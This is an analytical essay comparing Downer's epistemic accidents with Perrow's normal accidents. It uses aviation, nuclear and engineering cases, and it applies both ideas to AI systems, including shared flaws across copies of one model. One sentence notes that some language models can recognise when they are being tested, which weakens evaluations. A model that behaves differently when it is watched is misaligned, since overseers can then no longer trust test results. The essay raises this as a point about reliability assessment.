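On 24 June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 failed over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The cause was ash from a nearby volcano, a possibility nobody had considered. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash cloud. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight because its guidance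 software produced a number too big for the computer to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to a backup, which was running the same software and shut down a few milliseconds later.

Different teams can write separate versions of a program so that they do not all contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Engineers could test two versions as a pair to measure how often they fail together, but showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours would again require 3 billion hours of testing without a joint failure.

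### The assumption inside the bound

All of these figures are optimistic because they assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini say that they set aside doubts about this assumption to do the calculation. Butler and Finelli assume that the chance of failure is the same for every input, and note that testing would take even longer if the chance varied.

A hypothetical company runs a fleet of pumps in a dry laboratory for a total of 10 million hours without a failure. The formula gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 10 million hours. Outdoors, however, each pump is exposed to freezing fog, which never occurs in the laboratory, on average once in 10,000 hours. One exposure in ten makes the pump fail, so fog alone causes one failure in 100,000 hours, about 33 times the bound. If the laboratory had reproduced the weather, the pumps would have been exposed to fog about 1,000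 times and failed about 100 times.

More testing in the same dry room makes the error worse:

| Clean hours in the laboratory | Upper bound on failures per hour | Failures per hour from fog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The bound is ten times higher than the fog rate |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The two are equal |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | The bound is 33 times too low |
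| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | The bound is 10,000 times too low |

A company that promised no more than one pump failure in 10,000 hours would be right even if it had never thought about fog, but the same oversight would make a promise of one failure in a billion hours false.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini write that they would now put more emphasis on how confident people can be in such claims, and would express that confidence as a probability. Suppose the pump company admits a one in 100 chance that its tests missed something as bad as the fog. It should then expect a failure rate of at least one in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target of one in a billion. To meet the target, it would have to be at least 99.99 per cent sure that it had missed nothing of the kind, and another billion hours of testing in the dry laboratory would not make it any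 surer.

Testers can add a missing condition such as fog to a test. This is harder with some language models, which can recognise that they are being tested, because the missing condition may be real use itself.

### Uncertainty that engineers already accept

Engineers might answer that all this proves only that nothing is certain, which they already knew. Much of the engineering literature supports them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability by statistical testing is recognised in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Two writers on engineering, Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant, go further, saying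 that philosophical doubts hardly matter in practice. In Constant's words, "most of our stuff works most of the time", and engineers want things that are useful, whether or not the theory behind them is perfectly true.

Downer accepts much of this argument. Engineers have built pocket computers and rockets that land themselves on barges without solving the problem of relevance. But he answers that a reliability of one failure in a billion hours is a different sort of goal. He says it makes little sense to be modestly sure that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely. To claim that a failure will almost never happen is to claim to know almost everything that could cause it. The pump figures support his point, since the same gap in the tests was harmless to a claim of one level of reliability but invalidated a claim of a higher one.

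Officials have also claimed more certainty than engineers do. Downer quotes a head of the FAA who told the US Senate that when the agency calls an airline safe to fly, "There is no gray area." Littlewood and Strigini describe a subtler case in the industry's guidance on aircraft software. In their paraphrase, the software must have a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove this in practice, and so the software is certified by some other method that is not sufficient. They report that some people called this a caricature, while others used their argument to defend the guidance, saying that nobody can be expected to do the impossible.

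So the objection works against Downer only where people make modest claims or have better evidence than tests. Airliners' safety record does match the regulators' predictions, and he attributes this to decades of service with very similar designs, which a new kind of machine does not have.

There is no single limit on what engineers can show. Littlewood and Strigini complain that other writers credit them with limits of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, so designers can extend it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting parts low enough for analysts to model their failures accurately.

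### From "may" to "will"

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Downer writes that epistemic accidents "must exist", but the problem of relevance shows only that they may. For any particular wrong assumption, some test would expose it. That does not mean some set of tests would expose them all, and Downer is right that nobody could know they had run such a set. But by luck, engineers' remaining false beliefs might concern conditions that never arise, or might do no harm if those conditions do arise.

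Building a bridge twice as strong as the calculations require protects it against many loads that nobody thought of, as well as against mistakes in the calculations. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works because the engineer can identify what puts a structure under stress and leave a margin. Software usually has no equivalent. It fails when a particular combination of events occurs, and there is often no quantity a programmer could double to make it safer. A false belief can therefore lead to an accident more easily in software than in a bridge.

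The best argument that epistemic accidents will happen relies on the large number of assumptions involved. Suppose that the world's dangerous machines depend on 10,000 well-founded assumptions, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being false in a way that eventually causes an accident. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them causes an accident is about one in 22,000. An epistemic accident would then be almost certain, though nobody could say where it would happen.

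If the chance for each assumption were one in a million, however, the probability of at least one such accident would be only about 1 per cent. Logic cannot settle which figure is closer to the truth. The Comet's windows and the 747 in the volcanic ash suggest that one in a million is too low, if the engineers had good grounds for their beliefs in each case.

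## How epistemic accidents differ from Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable. He developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He too reasoned from a very large number of very small chances, in his case the chances that ordinary faults would coincide. The accidents he described can happen even if the engineers' beliefs about every part are true.

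### Three Mile Island, fault by fault

On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors overheated and about half of its core melted, though little radiation escaped. Downer summarises Perrow's account of what went wrong:

1. A water filter became blocked, and moisture leaking from it tripped the valves that let cold water into the cooling system.
2. Backup valves should have let in water by another route, but they were closed.
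3. A light in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed, but a tag hanging from a switch hid it.
4. A relief valve, the last automatic defence, did not work properly.
5. Another light misled the operators about the relief valve.

In the standard account, the relief valve opened as it should and then stuck open (Downer writes that it failed to open), and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed the valve was closed, thought the reactor had too much water rather than too little, and cut back the emergency supply. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) adds that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings.

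These faults were ordinary. Filters clog and valves stick in every large plant, and engineers design plants to survive such faults one at a time. A safety inspector who saw the tag that morning would have had no reason to connect it with a meltdown, because thousands of similar minor problems never cause an accident.

### Why rare coincidences happen often

A hypothetical plant has 1,000 parts, and any three that fail on the same day cause a disaster. The number of possible triples is (1,000 × 999 × 998) ÷ 6, or 166,167,000. If each triple has a one in 100 billion chance of failing together on a given day, the plant has about 0.00166 disasters a day on average, or one every 600 days. But an engineer who picked out one triple would wait 274 million years on average for it to fail.

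A plant with 100 parts has only 161,700 triples, so it would have a disaster about once every 1,700 years on average. Having ten times as many parts therefore makes this kind of coincidence about 1,000 times as frequent. The example exaggerates the danger because most combinations of faults in a real plant are harmless. But it also understates the danger, because real plants have far more than 1,000 parts and a fault such as a closed valve can go unnoticed for days.

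An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be unlikely during a system's life. If the smaller plant runs for 40 years, it has only about a 2 per cent chance of a disaster. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a paper by Shrivastava and colleagues that makes the same objection to Perrow, calling inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait for an accident is much longer than the system's life.

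Perrow used two properties to judge which systems are in most danger. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways, so operators struggle to work out what is happening. Tight coupling means that effects spread fast and automatically, so operators have little time to intervene. He drew the two properties as the axes of a grid, on which Downer and Williams and Yampolskiy place these examples:

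| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, large aircraft, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

A university is complex, but if its sociology department collapses, the physicists can carry on teaching. A train's route is simple, but the train cannot swerve when something blocks the track. In a nuclear plant, operators may have minutes to understand a combination of faults that nobody has seen before.

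Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. The complexity means people on the spot need freedom to investigate, but the tight coupling requires quick, rehearsed responses under central control. High reliability theorists reply that an organisation can do both by training everyone to the same priorities and then letting local staff make decisions.

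According to Downer, Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable rather than common. Perrow counted Three Mile Island as a normal accident but not Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl. He classed most accidents as component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to others along expected paths, and he thought good engineering and management could in principle prevent these. The loss of Flight 243's roof was a component failure accident in Perrow's terms, because a single structure failed from metal fatigue, a known cause. But Downer argues that nobody could have foreseen it, and he proposed the epistemic accident to cover such cases.

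### The five contrasts

Downer compares normal and epistemic accidents on five points, starting with why they are unpredictable. Engineers cannot predict a normal accident because there are too many possible combinations of faults to examine, whereas they miss an epistemic accident because they have relied on a false belief. Downer notes that engineers could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island with a near-perfect valve costing ten million dollars, but could not afford to spend that much on every part.

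A normal accident can happen without anyone holding a false belief. In the imaginary plant, an engineer who knew every probability exactly would still expect a disaster within two years, but could not tell which parts would cause it. So even if the engineers at Three Mile Island falsely believed that those faults would not coincide, it doesn't follow that every normal accident is also epistemic. Real accidents are harder to classify. If engineers assume that two backup valves will fail independently, and one technician then leaves both closed, the failure is due to both bad luck and a false assumption.

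Second, normal accidents are more likely in complex, tightly coupled systems, while epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative ones. An aircraft panel made of a new composite is simple on Perrow's grid, but engineers don't have decades of experience with it, as they do with aluminium. Perrow listed exotic new materials among the things that make aircraft safer, whereas Downer considers them a source of danger. They could both be right, since a new material can be stronger than the old one and also fail in a way nobody expects.

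Downer admits that innovativeness is hard to measure. The word is also slightly misleading, because Flight 243 involved a familiar material, aluminium, under a new combination of age, salt air and bad glue. A better measure would be how far people are using a machine outside the conditions they have experience with.

The clearest of the five differences is how likely the same accident is to recur. Downer says that if 10,000 identical reactors ran for 1,000 years, probably none would fail in the same way as Three Mile Island. The figures for the imaginary plant are consistent with this, since any given triple would have less than a 4 per cent chance of failing in that time. A false belief about a design, by contrast, applies to every machine built to that design.

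The Comet shows how quickly such an accident can recur. The first of the two aircraft lost in 1954 broke up over the Mediterranean in January. With the wreckage in the sea, investigators did not at first discover the stress at the corners of the windows. The airline suspended flights (Downer writes, incorrectly, that they stopped only after the second loss), and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against other possible causes, such as fire. None of these changes corrected the false belief, because the engineers had not found it. Flights resumed in late March, and the next Comet was lost about two weeks later.

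Three Mile Island fits the contrast less well than Downer suggests. The exact sequence of that accident may never recur, but its most dangerous part had already happened once, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators closed off the leak in time.

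Fourth, epistemic accidents challenge engineering theory, which normal accidents rarely do. A stuck valve teaches engineers nothing new about valves, because they already know that valves stick. After Flight 243, though, they had to revise their beliefs about how small cracks join up.

Downer's final contrast is that engineers can learn a great deal from an epistemic accident, which is likely to recur and challenges existing theory, but very little from a normal one. In his view, they learn from normal accidents only that unlikely combinations of faults will happen in complex, tightly coupled systems. This is too pessimistic. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required indicators that showed the actual position of relief valves, and they changed how operators were trained for emergencies. These changes made operators better at understanding many combinations of faults, not just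 the one that had occurred.

Engineers also can't learn from an epistemic accident until somebody finds the false belief behind it. Downer thinks other 737s would have failed in the same way if Flight 243 had vanished into the ocean. The Comet accidents support him, because the second happened before investigators had found the cause of the first.

### The DC-10 cargo door

Perrow's book includes some accidents that Downer thinks belong in a different category, such as those caused by the rear cargo door of the DC-10 airliner. Ground staff could close the door without fully engaging its latches, and the pressure inside the aircraft could then blow it open in flight. When this happened, air rushed out of the hold, and the cabin floor above collapsed and damaged the control cables running through it. The crew managed to land after it happened over Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972, but all 346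 people on board died when it happened near Paris in March 1974.

Downer objects that it was a component failure accident rather than a normal one, because a single latch mechanism was to blame and the accident recurred. In another footnote, he cites it as an epistemic accident that Perrow had called normal. These descriptions are compatible, since an accident can start with a single component and also result from a false belief.

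However, the manufacturer had no good reason to trust the door. In 1970, before the DC-10 entered service, a cargo door had blown open in a pressure test on the ground and the floor had collapsed. After the Windsor incident, an engineer at the company that built the fuselage warned in a memo that doors would come open again and that this would probably destroy an aircraft. Downer is right that the Paris crash was not a normal accident, but it was not an epistemic one either, because the test had exposed the danger four years earlier.

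### Can experts have a normal accident?

In *Normal Accidents of Expertise*, the philosopher Stephen Turner (2010) applies Perrow's theory to research. He argues that experts from many fields now work together on complex projects under time pressure, and that their mistakes can combine in ways that peer review and repeated experiments do not catch. If he is right, a normal accident in research can produce the kind of false belief that causes an epistemic accident.

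He begins with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which broke down nine days after it started up in September 2008. The probable cause was a badly soldered connection between two magnets. An electric arc punctured the enclosure around the liquid helium that cooled the magnets, the helium escaped faster than the relief valves could release it, and the pressure tore magnets from their supports. Staff had dismissed an early signal from a helium valve as insignificant. The damaged section was the only one of eight they had not tested.

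This accident resembles Three Mile Island, but the failure was in an instrument rather than in what people knew. The accident was also partly epistemic, because the designers of the relief valves had underestimated how fast helium could escape.

Turner's other example is the Homestake experiment, which began in 1970 at the bottom of a gold mine in South Dakota. Its leader, Raymond Davis, was counting neutrinos, tiny particles from the sun that pass through almost everything. He filled a huge vat with dry-cleaning fluid and measured the argon that formed when a neutrino struck a chlorine atom. He found only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. For three decades physicists suspected his chemistry, his calculations or the model of the sun. By 2001 they could explain the shortfall. Neutrinos change between three types on their way to Earth, and Davis's vat could detect only one.

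According to Turner, two errors interacted at Homestake. Physicists thought that neutrinos could not change type and that the detector would register all the neutrinos it was meant to catch. But the second belief follows from the first, so there was only one mistake. Anyone who built a similar detector would have got the same low count, and explaining it forced physicists to revise their theory of particles. In these respects Homestake looks like an epistemic accident, although nothing went wrong in the ordinary sense and Davis won a Nobel Prize. It is also a poor example of tight coupling, because physicists had thirty years to work on the problem.

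Turner's argument is more convincing for expert reports with deadlines. A panel might combine a slightly wrong measurement from one field with a slightly wrong model from another, and publish its conclusion before anyone who understands both has checked it. He shows that this could happen, but neither of his two main examples is a case of it.

### Hopkins's objections

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins is Perrow's best-known critic on these points. According to Downer, Hopkins complained that few accidents fit the theory, that people can argue about whether any particular accident was normal, and that the theory offers little help with prevention.

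Downer replies that a category can be important even if it is small. He treats the normal accident as an ideal type, a simplified model that real cases match more or less closely, so disputes about a particular case do not refute it. He also says it is useful to know that some accidents cannot be prevented, because then the only complete defence is not to build certain systems.

This answers the complaint about the number of cases, but only part of the complaint about classification. An ideal type can be useful even when people disagree about which cases fit it, but someone deciding whether to build a plant has to know where the plant belongs on the grid. Even Perrow's followers classify easy examples differently. Downer calls assembly lines tightly coupled because one stoppage halts everything, while Williams and Yampolskiy describe most manufacturing as loosely coupled. Epistemic accidents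 are also hard to classify, as the DC-10 shows, and the difficulty matters more for them because a company can use the label as an excuse.

### Perrow's grid applied to AI

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants or aircraft. The workings of these AI systems are opaque, so operators may not know which component has failed. The systems can also act faster than a person can intervene, especially in financial markets, computer networks or war. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company or an army that slows its system down may lose to one that does not.

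Maas makes an exception for slower uses. If a court uses an algorithm to help with sentencing, officials have time, at least in principle, to notice an error before acting on it. Much of his evidence comes from older automation. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq misidentified friendly aircraft, and the battery crews trusted the system. This supports his warning about speed and misplaced trust, but provides little evidence about models that learn their rules from data.

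Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's grid into a scoring system. Users rate the coupling and complexity around an AI component and look up the risk of a system accident, which ranges from low to catastrophic. They then rate the "knowledge gap", or how far the use of a technology exceeds people's understanding of it. This is close to Downer's innovativeness, so the method covers both normal and epistemic accidents, though Williams and Yampolskiy do not mention the latter.

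They tried the method on a robot vacuum cleaner, rating its knowledge gap as low and estimating the worst damage it could do at about $200. A footnote adds that, after they wrote this, a similar robot became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. This harm was worse than they had thought possible. People can rate only the gaps they have noticed, so a low score may mean that they understand a machine well or that they have overlooked a way it could cause harm.

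*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) described AI models as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. The paper predicted that this would change, and it has, since developers now routinely build agents, language models that operate other software and sometimes direct other models. The paper also added two properties to Perrow's complexity and tight coupling. These are availability, since anyone can copy and run many models, and incompleteness, since a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in a new setting.

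Bianchi and colleagues' examples fit Perrow's theory less well than their argument does. In one, software translated a man's "Good morning" as "Attack them", which got him into trouble with the police. In another, a child asked a voice assistant for a song and got pornography. In each case, a single model apparently made a mistake and other people or programs acted on it. Perrow would probably have called these component failure accidents. Bianchi and colleagues also say that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described, although according to Downer, Perrow did not class it as a normal accident.

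### One false assumption in many copies

Bianchi and colleagues cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence of complexity. Having so many parameters does make the model hard to understand, which is part of what Perrow meant. But parameters do not break independently, as valves do. When a model gives a harmful answer, each parameter usually still has the value that training gave it, and the computer has done the arithmetic correctly, so there may be no combination of faults behind the accident. The false belief is the developers' expectation that a model trained and tested in that way would handle the case well.

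Perrow's theory is more useful for the system around the model. An agent might act on an outdated file during a network failure while the employee who usually checks its work is on holiday. That would be a normal accident, and it would probably never happen again in the same way. Systems built from agents are complex, fast and new, so they are exposed to both normal and epistemic accidents.

The difference matters most when many people use identical copies of a model. Suppose 5,000 pharmacies use the same model to read handwritten prescriptions. Its developers trained and tested it on American handwriting and assumed that digits look much the same everywhere. Some Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, and the model reads it as a 7. If each pharmacy handles 200 prescriptions a day and this error occurs once in 100,000 prescriptions, each pharmacy will see it about every 500 days and may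 dismiss it as bad luck. But together the pharmacies handle a million prescriptions a day, so the model makes the same mistake about ten times a day.

A second copy of the model would be useless as a check if it misread the same digits. The backup computer on the Ariane 5 rocket was useless for this reason, because it had the same fault as the main one. But a checker that missed one error in 1,000, independently of the first model, would reduce the errors that got through from ten a day to one every 100 days.

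Maas recommends using a variety of AI designs so that they do not all fail together. This should help, but a model from another company may share the false assumption if its developers trained it on the same collection of handwriting. Models trained on the same data are even more likely to fail together than programs written by separate teams.

Bianchi and colleagues say that availability spreads the point of failure around the world. In normal accidents, more users create more opportunities for different coincidences. A shared false assumption is more dangerous because it can cause the same failure everywhere on the same day. But it is also easier to detect if someone collects the reports, because ten identical errors in ten towns form a pattern that no single pharmacy could see. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then correct the assumption for everyone at once, except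 people who have downloaded a copy.

Engineers may learn less from epistemic accidents in AI than Downer's fifth contrast implies. What they learned about cracks from Flight 243 also applied to other aircraft. But an AI developer can add European handwriting to the training data and remove the error without finding out what else the model has learned incorrectly. By the time anyone does, the company may have replaced the model with one that has different weaknesses. Maas adds that people may not recognise a near miss in an opaque system, so they lose the chance to learn from mistakes that do no harm.

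Investigators can also use recurrence as a test by running the same input again with everything else working properly. If the failure returns, a coincidence of faults elsewhere did not cause it. Language models' output is usually partly random, so investigators may have to repeat the test hundreds of times and compare how often the failure occurs. The test can rule out a normal accident, but it can't establish an epistemic one, because a defect that the developers knew about and left in place would recur just as reliably as one that nobody had any reason to suspect.

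## Telling an unforeseeable failure from an ignored warning

To separate a defect that nobody had reason to suspect from one that developers knew about and left in place, investigators have to find out what people could have known before the failure. The people involved often answer that no one could have foreseen it. That answer can cover four quite different situations:

1. No possible inquiry would have revealed the error.
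2. No inquiry that anyone could afford would have revealed it.
3. The people responsible did not know about it.
4. An outsider knew about it, but the people responsible did not listen.

Early versions of Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, sometimes divided numbers wrongly because a few entries were missing from a lookup table. Kroll and colleagues note that complete testing would have revealed the bug. But the chip could divide more than 10³⁸ different pairs of numbers, and a machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. The table had only 2,048 cells, so engineers could easily have checked every one. Intel's designers did not know about the missing entries at first. By the time Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, reported the wrong answers in October 1994, the company had found the fault itself but had not told its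 customers.

Downer argues that engineers cannot be sure which tests they need. This mainly supports claims that no practical inquiry would have revealed an error. There is almost always some possible inquiry that would have revealed it.

His argument cannot settle whether the people responsible knew, because that depends on the evidence in each case. They may also have been ignorant through negligence, for example because they never opened a report. If an outsider did know, then somebody could foresee the failure, but the people in charge may still have had good reasons to doubt her, especially if twenty other people were giving them different warnings.

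### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. People he had told the outcome rated it as more likely than people he had not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

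In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found the same effect in judgements about safety. They asked volunteers whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood, and more than three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. But when the researchers told other volunteers that a flood had happened, most of them said the city had been negligent not to pay. Warning people about the bias made no significant difference.

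As Perrow noticed, hindsight also makes ordinary irregularities look like warnings, especially if investigators ignore similar systems that never failed. Suppose one of 1,000 chemical plants explodes after its staff reported a sticking gauge. If 400 other plants had reported one too, a regulator who closed every plant with such a report would have closed 401 plants to prevent one explosion.

In a similar case, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 because its bolts were missing. A warning light for the cabin pressure system had come on during three earlier flights, and the airline had stopped using the aircraft on long flights over water. The NTSB found no sign that this seemingly obvious warning had anything to do with the panel.

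Warnings can still be real. Investigators can check whether a particular warning was real by asking what comparable people did with similar information before anyone knew the outcome.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency generators started, but about 45 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out all but one of them. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

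Downer argues that no engineering analysis could have identified this danger when the plant was built. Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov, whose 2011 article he cites as a challenge to his reading, nearly agree with him about that period. They say the original tsunami defences were arguably just about acceptable given the scientific data of the 1960s. But they say that from the 1970s on, the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and the regulators ignored new evidence about large earthquakes and tsunamis. At least one member of a government advisory committee had also clearly warned the regulators.

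*Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) gives figures that support Nöggerath and colleagues. The plant's licence was based on a maximum wave of 3.1 metres, the height of a tsunami that hit the Fukushima coast after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres, although the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling stood at only 4 metres. The 2011 wave was about 13 metres high just before it reached land.

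In the decade or so before the disaster, researchers found layers of sediment suggesting that massive tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of being hit by one. International guidance says nuclear plants should withstand events that happen only once in 10,000 years. In 2008 TEPCO simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and the results suggested that the company had badly underestimated the danger. It told the regulator about the results on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

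TEPCO's defence has some merit. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman says that the company ran the simulations voluntarily, under severe conditions and without a reasonable model of where the waves would start. A researcher who had studied the 869 tsunami had also said that applying his analysis to the plant would require further surveys. TEPCO carried out a survey in 2009 and 2010 and reported finding no sediment from that tsunami in the south of Fukushima prefecture. A commentary from the Rising Powers Initiative calls the evidence before the accident inconclusive and says this gave the authorities "plausible deniability".

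Seismologists were surprised as well. A government-funded body had estimated a 99 per cent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the nearby Miyagi region within thirty years, but the one that struck released nearly 200 times as much energy.

However, TEPCO could have protected the plant without resolving the seismological questions. Acton and Hibbs point out that it could have moved the generators to higher ground or put them in watertight rooms. Japanese operators knew that European operators had strengthened their defences after a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

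The best evidence comes from Tokai-2, a plant about 100 miles south of Fukushima Daiichi and run by another company. Before the tsunami, that company had begun building a wall around the plant's seawater pumps and sealing the pump rooms. Water got into one pit where the sealing was unfinished, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The other pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators. The case shows that another operator thought such work worthwhile without hindsight. It does not prove that similar work would have saved Fukushima Daiichi, because the wave at Tokai-2 was lower.

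Acton and Hibbs are careful about hindsight, writing only that better methods "might" have predicted the scale of the tsunami. Their argument about waterproofing is stronger because it does not depend on such a prediction. By 2008, TEPCO had good reason to doubt that the plant was safe from flooding, though it had no proof that the plant was unsafe. The original design may have been an honest mistake, but the decision to keep running the plant without better protection was closer to an ignored warning.

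Downer's claim about the original design is also too strong. Acton and Hibbs cite a list of twelve tsunamis of more than 10 metres in and around Japan since 1498. Engineers in the 1960s could have taken that history as a reason to plan for tsunamis higher than 3.1 metres, even without a theory of the earthquakes that caused them.

### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before January 1986, hot gas had eroded some of them, but nothing worse had happened. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the rings could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

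Vaughan's explanation is that NASA had gradually come to accept the erosion as normal. Downer thinks the evidence in her book supports another reading. In a complex machine, many parts behave slightly differently from what engineers predicted, and before the accident nobody could have been sure which differences mattered. Vaughan also holds that the danger signals were unclear at the time, but the two readings differ over whether a better organisation would have understood them.

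Downer's reading is plausible for the early flights but much less so for the night before the launch, when the engineers had correctly identified the danger as the effect of cold on the rings. They struggled to prove their case partly because one of the flights with damaged rings had taken off on a warm day, so damage did not seem to depend on temperature. That comparison left out the flights with no damage. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident included them, it found that damage had occurred on only three of the twenty flights with rings at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, but on all four with rings at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

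The commission knew which variable to examine, as investigators often do in hindsight, but the Thiokol engineers knew it too. The evidence was already in the files, and anyone could have plotted it by hand that evening.

The engineers also faced the wrong burden of proof. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how pressure to keep to the launch schedule had reversed it. NASA had once required people to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. Weak evidence of danger is enough to stop a launch under the older rule but not under the newer one. Whether a warning was good enough therefore depends partly on how much proof the organisation demanded.

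### The 737 MAX and the missing bolts

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had added MCAS to compensate for how larger engines changed the aircraft's handling. On both flights, MCAS was responding to faulty data from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

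Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and FAA guidance allowed this assumption. The NTSB explained in its 2019 safety recommendation report why Boeing's tests had not shown that the assumption was wrong. In the simulator, Boeing made the tail surface move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have made the control column shake and set off other alerts. The pilots on the two flights had to deal with all of these at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

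This is a clear example of the problem of relevance. In other respects, the crashes do not look like epistemic accidents. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing had a simulator and knew that sensors fail, so the missing test would not have been difficult or expensive.

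Kroll and colleagues describe another weak argument, in which Boeing told regulators that MCAS had worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development and judged each change acceptable, while FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification process.

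The second crash was foreseeable, whether or not the first was. By December 2018, the FAA had estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected pilots who had read its emergency instructions to respond correctly.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes these crashes to avoidable design shortcomings rather than classing them as epistemic accidents, his own category. He treats the Alaska Airlines panel as an even simpler case. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Downer wrote before investigators had finished, but the NTSB later confirmed that four bolts were missing from the plug. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair some rivets, then closed it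 without putting the bolts back. Nobody had recorded the removal.

Engineers learned nothing new about bolts from this failure. The false belief that the bolts were in place was also poorly founded, because the factory had no reliable way of checking. Downer excludes such cases, which makes his category more credible. He also claims that when a manufacturer is responsible for an airliner's failure, its experts "almost always" had rational grounds not to expect the accident. He offers no count to support this, and the DC-10 door and the 737 MAX are prominent exceptions.

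### How often were the hazards known?

Kroll and colleagues believe that known hazards explain most famous disasters, and some of their examples are very strong. Silicon Valley Bank's failure, for instance, was foreseeable. Its risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

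Pressure to build reactors quickly had led the Soviet nuclear industry to ignore design flaws before the Chernobyl accident. On the night of the accident, managers delayed a safety test for hours so that the plant could supply factories trying to meet their quotas. The delay left the reactor in a dangerous state that the late shift did not recognise.

These examples show that organisations sometimes ignore what they know, but not how often. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters that earlier researchers had explained by organisational failure. They list Fukushima and Bhopal but analyse neither. Their account still allows for epistemic accidents, because they accept that accidents can arise from unforeseen interactions and that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system.

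Their evidence about AI is similarly mixed. They cite testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. If she is right, Meta had a warning. But the developers of the healthcare model that underestimated Black patients' needs misunderstood their data rather than ignoring a known hazard. Even so, comparing patients' costs with their medical records could have exposed the mistake.

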